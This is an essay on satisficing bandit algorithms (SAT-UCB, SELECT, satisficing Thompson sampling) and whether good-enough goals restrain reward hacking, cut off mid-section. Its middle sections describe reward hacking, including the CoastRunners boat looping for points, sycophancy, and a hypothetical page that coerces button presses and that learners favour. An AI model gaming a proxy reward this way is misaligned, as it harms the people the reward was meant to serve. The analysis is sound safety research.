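# Does satisficing in bandit learning bear on AI safety?

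## What is a good-enough learner, and what safety problem might it help with?

Satisficing means looking through the options until you find one that is good enough, then taking it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", and contrasted it with maximizing, the search for the best option. Researchers who study bandit problems, which are among the simplest settings in which a machine learns by trial and error, use satisficing to help the machine learn in fewer trials. AI safety researchers have proposed agents that aim for a good-enough result because they worry about what a machine might do if it maximized a goal that its designers had specified slightly wrong. It is not obvious that the results on bandits are useful for AI safety.

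### A bandit with five arms

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that varies by chance. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner does not know at the start. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, and the problem imagines a machine with several arms. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) explains the nickname by noting that in the long run a slot machine takes people's money as effectively as a human bandit does. Lai and Robbins thought clinical trials a worthier setting, with several treatments of unknown effect and a long line of patients.

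A smaller example will do. Suppose a company has written five versions of a help page, A to E, and shows one of them to each visitor who asks a certain question. A button on the page reads "this helped". A press counts as a reward of 1 and no press as 0, so the average reward of a page is the share of its visitors who press. The company does not know these shares, but here they are:

| Page | Average reward | Shortfall from the best page | Shortfall from a threshold of 0.60 |
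|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

After ten visitors to each page, D may well look better than E by luck. The learner therefore has to divide later visitors between pages it has little data on (exploration) and the page that has done best so far (exploitation).

Researchers usually score a learner by its regret, the total average reward that it loses by not always playing the best arm:

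Regret after T plays = (μ* − μ_1) + (μ* − μ_2) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ_t is the average reward of the arm that the learner plays at step t. Since the learner's picks depend on chance, researchers report the expected value of the sum. Showing each of the five pages to 100 visitors adds 70 + 40 + 25 + 20 = 155 presses to the regret. Showing D to everyone afterwards adds another 0.20 of a press for every later visitor. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) point out in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* that only someone who already knows the averages can calculate regret, so it is used to analyse algorithms and the learner never observes it.

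Satisficing regret replaces the best arm with a threshold S, the average reward that counts as good enough:

Satisficing regret after T plays = max(S − μ_1, 0) + max(S − μ_2, 0) + … + max(S − μ_T, 0)

With S at 0.60, the same trial of 100 visitors per page has a total shortfall of 40 + 10 = 50, and showing D to everyone afterwards adds nothing to it. Showing E would also add nothing, and E gets no credit for its extra 0.20 over D. The threshold applies to the average, so D is good enough even though it fails three visitors in ten.

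*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) gives a formula for satisficing regret that averages over chance before taking the maximum. Read literally, it would assign no regret to a learner that tossed a coin between B and E at every visit, because the two average 0.70, even though half the visitors would get a page below the threshold. The paper's proofs, however, add up the shortfall arm by arm, so this learner incurs a regret of 0.10 each time it picks B. That is the sensible reading, and it agrees with *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024), which describes the same quantity as the "cumulative deficit" of the chosen arm.

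A good-enough learner is then a bandit algorithm whose designers built it to keep satisficing regret low.

### Why anyone would settle for less than the best

Simon objected to the textbook economic model of a person who knows every option, can compute what follows from each, and can rank the results on one scale. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), instead describes a person who must search for options, forms an aspiration about how good an option to find, and takes the first one that meets it. Simon knew that economists could preserve maximizing by including the cost of search, and he had done so himself for the sale of a house. He objected that this requires people to estimate the costs and returns of further search when their situation is already too complicated to calculate.

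Simon's aspiration levels also change, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. He allowed that, in the long run, a chooser who adjusts this way might choose as a maximizer who counts search costs would. This matters if a good-enough goal is meant to restrain a learner, because a threshold that rises whenever the learner does well may still lead it to the best arm, only more slowly. Michel and colleagues avoid this complication by fixing the threshold in advance.

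Bandit researchers took up the idea because finding the best arm takes samples. Michel and colleagues give the example of a commuter who is content with any route that gets him to work on time and gains little from finding the fastest. Feng and colleagues describe a cloud service operator who must answer, say, 99% of requests within a time limit and doesn't need the configuration with the highest possible percentage. According to Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, many learning tasks are similar, with plenty of good ways to do them and no best way that stands out.

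Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays, for any rule that does reasonably well whatever the averages happen to be. (This condition excludes rules such as "always play E", which has no regret on this problem but would do very badly on most others.) Applied to the five pages, their formula gives a floor in the long run of about 3.7 times the natural logarithm of the number of visitors, or roughly 34 lost presses after ten thousand visitors and 51 after a million. The floor keeps rising slowly, and about two thirds of it comes from C and D, the pages that are good but not quite the best.

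It never stops because the learner cannot rule out a mistake about an arm it has given up. Suppose D's real share were 0.91. A rule that does well in every case would then have to show D to nearly everybody. But a short run of unlucky visitors looks much the same whether the share is 0.70 or 0.91, so no fixed number of trials is enough to drop D for good. The learner has to keep checking D, less and less often, for as long as it runs.

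Satisficing regret avoids this problem. When the threshold is reachable and the best arm lies above it, certain algorithms keep satisficing regret below a constant however long they run. The improvement comes from which mistakes add to regret. The comparison is no easier, since D is closer to the threshold of 0.60 than it is to E. If the learner settles on B, every further visitor provides another measurement of B, its running average sinks toward 0.50, and the learner moves on. If it settles on D and never discovers that E gets more presses, its satisficing regret doesn't increase. Its ordinary regret does, and no number of visitors to D will reveal the mistake.

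Reverdy and colleagues argued that satisficing regret must also grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues later traced the error in this argument to its use of a theorem about learners that must find every arm above the threshold, whereas a satisficing learner needs to find only one.

The guarantee is narrower than it may sound, because "constant" only means constant in time. The constant in Michel and colleagues' bound grows large when the best arm barely clears the threshold. Some regret is unavoidable, because a learner can only find out that B falls short by showing it to people. A learner that has settled on D still loses 0.20 per visitor by the ordinary measure of regret. If the threshold is 0.95, which none of the five pages reaches, satisficing regret rises with every visitor whatever the learner does.

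### When the reward is the wrong thing to want

Everything so far assumes that the reward measures what the designers care about. The company in the example cares whether visitors solve their problem, but it counts button presses because they are easy to count.

Simon saw a human version of this problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two city agencies jointly managed the playgrounds and agreed on the purpose of the programme, but they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much a dollar spent on either served that purpose, so the managers fell back on more immediate goals. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people cannot connect their actions to their real goal, they judge those actions by a lesser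 goal that they can connect them to. A measured reward is a lesser goal of that kind, and a machine can pursue it far more persistently than the playground managers could pursue theirs.

The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the way rather than for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The trained agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

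Safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward without delivering the true value, the thing the designers want. Anthropic classes the same boat race as "specification gaming", along with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI considered the game itself harmless and amusing, but worried that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want and so use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which usually work but sometimes lead to dangerous actions.

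The help pages can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that on pages A to D, the share of visitors who press the button equals the share who solve their problem. Page E opens in a window that closes only when the visitor presses "this helped", so 90% press it but only 10% solve their problem. From A to D, pages with a higher measured reward help more visitors, and D helps the most. E has a higher measured reward than D but helps the fewest visitors. A learner that is excellent by the standard of Lai and Robbins will end up showing E to almost everybody.

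This is the worry about optimization pressure, which means how strongly a procedure selects for high measured reward. Weak selection mostly finds options that are good in both measured reward and real value. Strong selection also finds options that raise the measured reward without the value, if any exist. OpenAI's listed remedies for the boat were imitating human players, using human feedback and transferring lessons from similar games, all of which replace or repair the reward. A learner with a good-enough goal keeps the flawed reward but seeks less of it. Safety proposals do this in different ways. Quantilizers, for instance, pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, while aspiration-based agents try to bring an expected total to a given value or into a given range.

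### Saving samples and showing restraint

Reverdy and colleagues write that maximizing can be unreasonable because the objective is poorly defined or because the optimization takes too many resources. These two motives are easy to confuse, but saving samples limits how much the learner finds out, whereas restraint in pursuing a poorly defined objective limits what it does.

Suppose one learner happens to show E first. Nine of the first ten visitors press the button, the average clears 0.60, and the learner shows E to everybody from then on. It has explored very little and its satisficing regret stays at zero, but it has picked the page that does visitors the least good. A second learner measures all five pages on a hundred thousand visitors and then shows D, because its goal is an average close to 0.70. It wastes many samples, yet it is the restrained one. Satisficing regret doesn't favour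 it, because the regret is zero for any average above the threshold.

The word "exploitation" adds to the confusion. In bandit papers it means playing the arm that looks best so far, with no suggestion of cheating. A learner that shows D because D has the best record is exploiting but not reward hacking. A learner that tries E for the first time is exploring, but the visitor who gets E still has to press the button. Less exploitation in the bandit sense therefore does not mean less reward hacking.

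The two purposes may still be linked, if only by accident. A satisficer of Simon's kind that goes through the pages in random order, measures each one accurately, and stops at the first that clears 0.60 is equally likely to stop at C, D or E. It therefore ends up with the harmful page, E, one time in three, while a successful maximizer ends up there practically always. This difference is a side effect of a rule that Simon designed for other reasons. It depends on the order of search, on how many pages like E there are, and on the learner stopping at the first acceptable page, which an algorithm with low satisficing regret need not do.

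The remaining questions are whether good-enough learners, as researchers actually build them, behave less extremely than maximizers and end up on arms like E less often, and whether their guarantees transfer to safety problems. Michel and colleagues proved results about measured reward, assuming fixed averages, a reachable threshold, and choices that don't affect which options come next. A safety case would need results about true value, for agents whose actions change what they can do next.

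## When is a good-enough goal really a maximizing goal?

If the threshold S is reachable, a learner that always plays the best arm has zero satisficing regret, because the best arm's average μ* is at least S and the shortfall max(S − μ*, 0) is zero at every step. On the five help pages, with S at 0.60, a learner that shows E to every visitor has zero satisficing regret. So does a learner that shows only C, and so does one that picks among C, D and E at random. Satisficing regret therefore cannot be used to distinguish a restrained learner from a maximizer.

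Much the same is true of maximizers that still have to find the best arm. Since S is no higher than μ*, no arm falls short of S by more than it falls short of μ*, so a learner's satisficing regret never exceeds its ordinary regret. Good-enough learners still do better in the long run, as Michel and colleagues point out, but the difference can be small. On the help pages, a maximizer that exactly matched Lai and Robbins's floor would fall short of 0.60 by a total of about 7 presses after a million visitors, all from showing A and B. Nearly all other visitors would have seen E, which adds no shortfall.

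Satisficing regret is zero for every acceptable arm, so if a good-enough learner ends up on a page other than E, the cause is how its algorithm chooses among those arms. If no page can reach the threshold S, there are no acceptable arms to choose among. With S at 0.95, every page's shortfall from S is its ordinary regret plus a constant 0.05, so a learner that minimizes the shortfall also minimizes ordinary regret.

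### How high the threshold is, and how sure the learner must be

Reverdy and colleagues sort good-enough goals by the threshold and by δ, the amount of doubt the learner may have about whether an arm meets the threshold. In their version of satisficing regret, a play adds its shortfall only if the learner's own probability that the arm is good enough is 1 − δ or less. With δ at 0.05, a learner that is more than 95% sure of its arm adds no regret, even if it is wrong. With δ at 0, the learner's probability would have to exceed 1 to avoid regret this way, so every shortfall counts.

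For the threshold, the dividing line is the average of the second-best arm, which on the help pages is D's 0.70. A threshold above that line leaves one acceptable arm, and a threshold on or below it leaves at least two. Crossing the two settings gives four problems:

| Threshold | The learner wants certainty (δ = 0) | The learner accepts some doubt (δ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the second-best arm (say S = 0.80) | Find E, and never stop checking the other pages: the standard bandit problem | Find E, and stop checking once it is, say, 95% sure |
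| At or below the second-best arm (say S = 0.60) | Find any of C, D and E, and never be satisfied that it has | Find any of C, D and E, and stop checking once it is, say, 95% sure |

With S at 0.80, the learner has the same task as a maximizer, since only E is good enough. Reverdy and colleagues note that choosing such a threshold amounts to assuming that the agent seeks the highest average reward. The algorithms they give for that row don't use the value of S.

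A learner that accepts some doubt about which arm is best still searches for the best arm. Reverdy and colleagues simulated four arms with average rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and compared an ordinary maximizing algorithm with a version that required only 95% confidence that it had found the best arm. Over 100 runs, the second version switched between arms about half as often and collected almost the same total reward, because it still mostly played the best arm. Accepting 95% confidence doesn't make the learner less extreme, because the threshold applies to the search and not to the reward.

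The saving also depends partly on how regret is counted. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, point out that Reverdy and colleagues get a finite regret for δ above 0 by counting the regret that occurs with probability δ as zero. Suppose a learner with S at 0.60 settles on B in one run out of twenty. In that run it loses 0.10 of a press for every visitor from then on. Averaged over all runs, the loss is 0.005 of a press per visitor, and it continues indefinitely.

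Demanding certainty causes a different difficulty, because no finite number of visitors can make a learner certain of a page's average. Reverdy and colleagues therefore conclude that a learner with δ at 0 never stops exploring. That is right for a maximizer with no outside information, but it needs qualifying for a learner that knows a reachable threshold. Such a learner never becomes certain of D either, but it can keep checking D itself and make only a limited number of visits, on average, to A and B.

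### When each reward has to clear the bar

Everything so far concerns averages, but a designer might care instead about how often a single result is acceptable. Reverdy and colleagues define a second family of goals for this case. They illustrate the difference with an animal that needs a certain amount of food each day. If it makes many small foraging decisions a day, it will get enough food as long as the average is high enough. If one decision takes up the whole day, each outcome has to be sufficient.

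*Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2021; first presented at a conference in 2014) studies the simplest goal of this kind. The designer sets a level M, and the learner tries to get as many successes as possible, where a success is any single reward of at least M. This is a standard bandit problem with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, although it resembles satisficing in that rewards far above M count the same as rewards just above it. The learner wants the arm with the highest success rate, and Lai and Robbins's lower bound applies to the successes it loses while learning which arm that is. Feng and colleagues likewise consider such problems closer to conventional bandits than to satisficing on average rewards.

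For the help pages, any level M between 0 and 1 gives the same result. A visitor's reward is either 1 or 0, and it exceeds M exactly when the visitor presses the button. A page's success rate therefore equals its average reward, so a learner that maximizes good-enough visits is maximizing presses and will end up on E.

When rewards vary continuously, the level does make a difference. Suppose the rewards of each arm follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average m and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). A reward can be written as m + σz, where z comes from the standard bell curve with average 0 and deviation 1. It reaches M when z is at least (M − m)/σ, and because the curve is symmetric, the chance of this is

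Chance of success = Φ((m − M)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ rises steadily with x. The arm with the best chance of success is therefore the arm with the highest value of (m − M)/σ, the number of deviations by which its average exceeds the level. Reverdy and Leonard use this to solve the problem with an ordinary maximizing algorithm. They subtract M from each reward, divide by the arm's deviation, which they assume the learner knows, and let the algorithm maximize the result. Reverdy and colleagues extend the equivalence to all four combinations of threshold and doubt, and note that it also holds for some other families of distributions, including the uniform.

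Reverdy and Leonard describe this goal as risk-averse, meaning that the learner prefers smaller, steadier rewards to larger, more variable ones. In their example, M is 2 and the four arms have average rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The learner should choose the third arm because it reaches 2 84% of the time, while the fourth has the highest average but reaches 2 only about 75% of the time.

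The description fails when the level is high compared with what the arms offer. Take two arms, A with an average of 1 and a deviation of 0.5, and B with an average of 0 and a deviation of 2 (these are new arms, not the help pages):

| Level M | Chance that A reaches it | Chance that B reaches it | The learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | B |

With M at 2, the learner gives up one unit of average reward to play the arm with more spread, and accepts a 16% chance of a reward below −2. With A, a reward that low would occur about once in a billion plays. The learner's preference switches at M = 4/3, where each arm succeeds about 25% of the time.

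A larger standard deviation makes an arm's rewards less likely to exceed M if its average is above M, and more likely if its average is below. The learner is therefore cautious as long as some arm's average is above M, but favors spread once none is. Satisficing regret has no such reversal because it compares averages with S. With S at 2, A's average falls short by 1 and B's by 2, so the learner would prefer A. The same threshold of 2 thus produces a learner that gambles or a fairly sensible one, depending on whether the designer applies it to single rewards or to averages.

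### As sure as possible of a modest target

A low target avoids the gamble, but it does not limit how hard an agent tries to reach it, which worries AI safety researchers. They imagine an agent that wants to be as certain as possible of delivering a small number of some product. It could do this with 99.9% certainty by ordinary means, but because 99.99% is better, it has a reason to take further and perhaps drastic steps.

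The help pages give a small version of this that we can calculate exactly. Suppose a learner already knows the five averages and must choose one page to show to all 1,000 of the company's visitors, with the goal of maximizing the chance of at least 600 presses. With C, it would miss the target in about one batch of visitors in two thousand, which most companies would find acceptable. With D, it would miss in fewer than one in a hundred billion. The risk with E is smaller still, so the learner shows E, the page that helps the fewest visitors.

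Lowering the target doesn't change the learner's choice, because the chance of reaching any given number of presses rises with a page's average. The learner would rank the pages as a maximizer does and choose E even if the company asked for 300 presses, or for one. This depends on the rewards being 0 or 1, because a page's average then determines its reliability. With Gaussian rewards and a level M that some arm's average exceeds, the learner might well prefer a steady arm to the one with the highest average. But it would still be maximizing the number of standard deviations by which an arm's average exceeds M.

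One remedy is to apply a second threshold, this time to the chance of success. Reverdy and colleagues do this in their second family of goals, where an arm is satisfying if its success rate is at least a set value Π. If the company asks for a 99% chance of 600 presses, then C, D and E all qualify and the learner has nothing to gain by moving from C to E. But if δ, the allowed doubt, is 0, the learner must be certain that the chance is at least 99%, so it again has a goal it can never fully reach. To avoid open-ended goals, the designer has to accept "good enough" for the reward, for the chance of getting it, and for the learner's confidence in that chance.

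In a bandit problem the consequences are mild, because a learner with doubts can only play an arm again. The safety worry concerns agents with more options, such as gathering spare resources in case something goes wrong.

### A threshold that only the best arm can meet

Some researchers choose a good-enough goal because it finds the maximum faster. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi define an "optimal aspiration level", halfway between the averages of the best and second-best arms:

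R = (μ_best + μ_second) / 2

On the help pages, this is (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80. Only E reaches that level, so a learner that satisfices also has to find the best page.

They combine this level with a simple rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. The learner gives every arm a score and plays the arm with the highest one:

Score = n × (E − R)

Here n is the number of times the learner has played the arm and E is the arm's average reward so far. If no arm has reached R, all the scores are negative, and an arm with few plays tends to have the least negative score, so the learner tends to explore. If some arms have reached R, their scores are positive and grow with the number of plays, so the learner favours a well-tested arm over one that has done better in a few trials.

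Suppose page D has had 30 visitors and 21 presses, an average of 0.70, and page E has had 10 visitors and 8 presses, an average of 0.80. With R at 0.60, D scores 30 × 0.10 = 3 and E scores 10 × 0.20 = 2, so the learner stays with D. With R at 0.80, D scores 30 × (−0.10) = −3 and E scores 0, so the learner switches to E. It will keep choosing E in the long run, because each further visitor changes a page's score, on average, by the page's true average minus R. E gains 0.10 per visitor and D loses 0.10. The score of any page with a true average below R keeps falling until another page overtakes it.

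Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that, for any level that at least one arm exceeds, the learner eventually plays only arms above it. For the optimal level, they also derive a finite upper bound on ordinary regret, which counts every play of a second-best arm. For the five help pages, their formula gives a loss of at most about 32 presses, however many visitors come. Lai and Robbins's lower bound for learners that aren't given the optimal level exceeds that figure within ten thousand visitors.

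Their derivation uses some approximations, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but in their simulations the regret stayed below the calculated limit. In one simulation, the success rates of two arms differed by only 0.002, and after a million plays the learner was choosing the better arm in nearly every run. In another, with a hundred arms, the rule had lower regret than standard algorithms such as UCB1-Tuned. UCB1-Tuned was not given a value separating the best arm from the rest, so the comparison mainly shows how much having one helps.

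None of this contradicts Lai and Robbins, because a learner that knows exactly one page exceeds 0.80 no longer has to do well for every possible set of averages. It can stop checking D as E's average settles above 0.80. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi admit that having this level is "a type of 'cheating'", since a real learner seldom knows the gap between the top two arms before it has found them. They mention early work on an algorithm that would find the level as it learns, and suggest running several learners side by side, each with a higher level than the last. If one succeeds and the next one up fails, the best arm's average lies between their levels, and further rounds can narrow the interval. A good-enough learner used this way is part of a maximizer.

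Minami, Kono and Takahashi continue the practice in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021), which extends the rule to bandits where the learner sees some features of each case before it chooses. They write that with an optimal level the agent "will continue to explore without being satisfied until the optimal action is discovered". They also see satisficing as a way for a business to enter its own goals as thresholds, and compare it to telling students the pass mark before an exam. But most pass marks let many students through, whereas an optimal level is like a pass mark set between the two best scores, which only the top student reaches.

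For safety, this means we can't tell from a threshold's value alone whether it restrains the learner. Only E, the page with the misleading window, reaches 0.80, so a learner that accepts nothing less will search until it finds E. The company might still think 0.80 a moderate request, because it is well below E's 0.90. If cheating scores higher than every honest option, any threshold between the best honest score and the cheating score selects the cheat, and the designers usually won't know where that range is. Reverdy and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user and call it an open problem.

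### What each goal does with overshooting

Under the goals so far, going above S either earns a learner more or makes no difference. Aspiration-based agents instead try to make the expected total equal S, so too much is as bad as too little. When S is 0.60, this goal rules out showing E to everybody but still allows showing it to some visitors. Showing B to one visitor in three and C to the rest gives an average of exactly 0.60, and so does showing A to three visitors in seven and E to the other four. The two mixtures are equally good on measured reward alone.

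| Goal | Effect of going above S | Choice on the help pages with S = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average reward | Always an improvement | E |
| Reach at least S on average | None | C, D, E or any mixture of them |
| Maximize the chance of reaching S | None once S is reached, but aiming higher can make a miss less likely | E, if the target is 600 presses from 1,000 visitors |
| Hit S on average | Counts as a miss, like falling below S | Any mixture that averages 0.60, with or without E |

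## Which option does a good-enough learner settle on?

The algorithm determines which of the arms that meet the threshold the learner ends up playing. Satisficing Thompson sampling settles on the first arm it tries that is close enough to the best. SELECT usually ends up on the best arm or one near it. SAT-UCB can do either, because it doesn't specify how to choose among the arms that meet the threshold, and its proven guarantee holds for any choice.

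### SAT-UCB leaves the choice open

Michel and colleagues built SAT-UCB around an upper confidence bound, which is an arm's running average plus a margin for what the learner doesn't yet know about it:

Upper bound = running average + √(2 ln f / n), with f = 1 + t (ln t)²

Here n is the number of times the learner has played the arm, t is the total number of plays, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin shrinks as the learner plays the arm and grows slowly while it plays others. Early on, the margin is very wide. After 50 visitors, a help page shown to ten of them has a margin of 1.15, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. UCB1, a standard maximizing algorithm, plays the arm with the highest upper bound at every step.

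SAT-UCB plays every arm once and then works down this list at each step:

1. If any running average is at least S, play one of the arms that reach it.
2. Otherwise, if any upper bound is at least S, pick one of those arms at random.
3. Otherwise, do what UCB1 would do.

Step 3 is for thresholds that no arm seems able to reach. Step 2 keeps the learner exploring as long as an acceptable arm may exist. The learner settles in step 1, which doesn't specify the arm if several qualify. Suppose the company has shown C to 100 visitors and counted 65 presses, D to 400 visitors with 280 presses, and E to 10 visitors with 9 presses. All three averages are above 0.60, and the next visitor's page depends on the rule that the programmer adds:

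| Rule for choosing among the arms in step 1 | Next page |
|---|---|
| Highest running average | E |
| Highest upper bound (UCB1) | E |
| Largest share of the confidence interval above S | D |
| Running average closest to S | C |

Michel and colleagues tried the first three rules, and their scheme would also allow the fourth. The interval in the third rule extends one margin on either side of the running average. While part of an arm's interval lies below S, the rule scores the arm by √n × (average − S), which gives D a score of 2.0, E 0.95 and C 0.5. Like Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's risk-sensitive rule, it favors well-tested arms. Once an arm's whole interval lies above S, its score stops rising, so E's extra presses no longer count.

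The proof covers all four rules. For any threshold below the best arm's average,

Satisficing regret ≤ the sum, over all arms below S, of Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/G²

where Δ is the arm's shortfall from S and G is the amount by which the best arm exceeds S. On the help pages, with S at 0.60, the bound is about 64 presses however many visitors come, and it is the same for a learner that ends up showing C as for one that ends up showing E.

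E, the faulty page, also improves the bound by setting G at 0.30. If the company deleted it, D would be the best page, G would fall to 0.10, and the bound would rise to about 376 presses. An arm far above S is easy to recognize, whether it is faulty or good. A designer who compared the two guarantees would see only that the problem looks easier with E included.

The rules settle on different options in the long run. A learner that plays the highest running average will usually settle on E, because E has the highest average once the learner has a fair sample of it. But one visitor in ten doesn't press the button on E, and if E's first visitor is one of these, E starts with an average of 0 and the learner won't return to it unless every other page drops below 0.60. A learner that applies UCB1 in step 1 maximizes among the arms that currently look acceptable. The interval rule tends to keep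 whichever acceptable arm gets ahead early.

Michel and colleagues compared the three rules on 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, which four arms met. The interval rule had the lowest satisficing regret. In a single run they show as an illustration, the learner soon concentrates on an acceptable arm, but the averages over 100 runs are of regret, which can't show which of the four arms it was. Michel's later paper, *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), extends the approach to tasks of many steps. The learner computes the best strategy according to its current estimates and follows it if its estimated average clears the threshold. This builds in maximizing, since the learner never considers a strategy that is merely good enough.

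### SELECT looks for the best arm first

SAT-UCB tries every arm, which is impractical if there are very many. A shop choosing a price, for example, has a continuous range of options, and some will fall short of the threshold by a tiny amount. An arm that falls short by δ takes on the order of 1/δ² plays to rule out, so SAT-UCB could spend arbitrarily long on a near miss. Feng and colleagues designed SELECT (satisficing regret minimization via sampling and lower confidence bound testing) for such problems, although it also works with a handful of arms.

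SELECT works in rounds. For an ordinary bandit with a fixed number of arms, round i goes as follows:

1. Run a standard maximizing algorithm, such as UCB1, for 4ⁱ plays. Pick one of those plays at random, and take its arm as the candidate.
2. Play the candidate another 4ⁱ times.
3. Keep playing the candidate for as long as its lower confidence bound is at least S. When the bound falls below S, start the next round.

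The lower bound in step 3 is the candidate's average since the start of step 2, minus a margin:

Lower bound = average − √(4 ln n / n)

where n is the number of plays since the start of step 2.

SELECT finds an acceptable arm by looking for the best one. Step 1 favors arms with high measured reward because an arm's chance of becoming the candidate equals its share of the plays, and a maximizing algorithm gives a growing share to the best arm. Feng and colleagues' proof depends on showing that the expected gap between the candidate's reward and the best arm's shrinks by roughly half with each round. Once that gap is much smaller than the amount by which the best arm exceeds S, the candidate is probably acceptable too.

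Step 3 also favors arms with high average rewards, because a candidate stays only if it clears S by a margin, and that margin is wide in early rounds. An example with the paper's constants shows the size of this effect. The example is not from the paper, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and its rewards have normal noise with a variance of 1. The threshold is 0.60, an honest arm has an average reward of 0.70, and a faulty arm has a measured average of 1.00. The last two columns give each arm's chance of passing the first test after step 2 if it is the candidate.

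| Round | Plays in step 2 | Margin | Average needed | Honest arm passes | Faulty arm passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.05% | 19% |
| 4 | 256 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 2% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 74% | 100% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 0.05 | 0.65 | almost 100% | 100% |

In round 4, for example, the average of 256 plays has a standard error of 1/16, or about 0.06. The honest arm would have to come out 0.19 above its true average to pass, which is more than three standard errors. The faulty arm passes unless it comes out more than 0.11 below its true average. (The learner repeats the test after every further play, so the chance of staying for good is slightly lower than these figures.)

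Both arms meet the threshold, but for two consecutive rounds the learner would almost certainly keep the faulty arm and reject the honest one. Even if step 1 proposed the two arms equally often, the learner would settle on the honest arm in only about one run in nine. In practice, step 1 would propose the honest arm less than half the time. For this kind of noise, Lai and Robbins's long-run lower bound on plays of the honest arm is 2 ln T divided by the square of the gap between the arms, or about 185 of the 4,096 plays in round 6. A maximizing algorithm that matched this bound would make the honest arm the candidate about one time in 22.

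SELECT in effect goes through the acceptable help pages in the same order, from best to worst. Because their rewards never exceed 1, no page can pass in the first three rounds, even if every visitor presses the button. In round 4 a page needs 89% of its visitors to press, and E reaches that about two times in three. D has almost no chance until round 6, when it passes about 92% of the time, and C has almost none until round 7. Counting earlier rounds, the learner could accept E after 680 visitors, but it wouldn't accept D before about 11,000 or C before about 44,000.

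This approach is sensible by its own standard, because the further an arm is above S, the easier it is to tell from an arm just below S. Feng and colleagues prove that satisficing regret with K arms is at most about K/G, ignoring logarithmic factors, where G is again the amount by which the best arm exceeds S. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. As with SAT-UCB, a faulty arm with a high measured reward makes G larger and improves the guarantee.

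The preference in step 3 comes from the minus sign in the lower bound. Feng and colleagues mention using an upper bound instead, so that the candidate stays until the evidence shows that it falls short. In the example above, the honest arm would then pass the first test more than 99% of the time, even in round 1 after only four plays. The learner would usually keep its first candidate, and the honest arm would have a nearly even chance of being that candidate because the maximizing algorithm has learned very little by then.

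The upper bound makes the learner slower to drop an option that falls short, though. If the first candidate were B, with its average of 0.50, the learner would show it to about 3,200 visitors before B's upper bound fell below 0.60. With the lower bound, it would usually give B up as soon as step 2 ended. Feng and colleagues chose the lower bound because they wanted the learner to drop near misses quickly.

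Two variants keep the lower bound in step 3 and so keep the preference. SELECT-BoBW (for "best of both worlds") adds an upper-bound test to step 2, which lets the learner abandon a bad candidate early but doesn't affect the choice between C and E. SELECT-LITE makes very large losses less likely by lengthening its rounds more gradually and using wider margins, which reduce the loss from a single unlucky choice.

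### Satisficing Thompson sampling takes the first arm that is close enough

Thompson sampling is a maximizing algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. At each step, it draws one value for each arm from these distributions and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm the learner knows little about has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the learner tries it again.

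Thompson sampling can fail to settle on an arm when there are very many to choose from. Russo and Van Roy (2018) give an example in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, where the arms' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rewards have no noise, so one play reveals an arm's average exactly. With infinitely many arms, Thompson sampling never plays the same arm twice, because the value it samples for some untried arm is always higher than any average it has seen. A learner that took the first arm with an average of at least 0.95 would need about 20 tries on average, however many arms there were.

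Satisficing Thompson sampling builds this into the algorithm. The designer sets a tolerance D (not to be confused with page D), and the learner aims for an arm within D of the best possible average R*. At each step:

1. Draw a plausible average for every arm tried so far.
2. Go through those arms in the order in which the learner first tried them, and play the first one whose draw is at least R* − D.
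3. If none qualifies, try a new arm.

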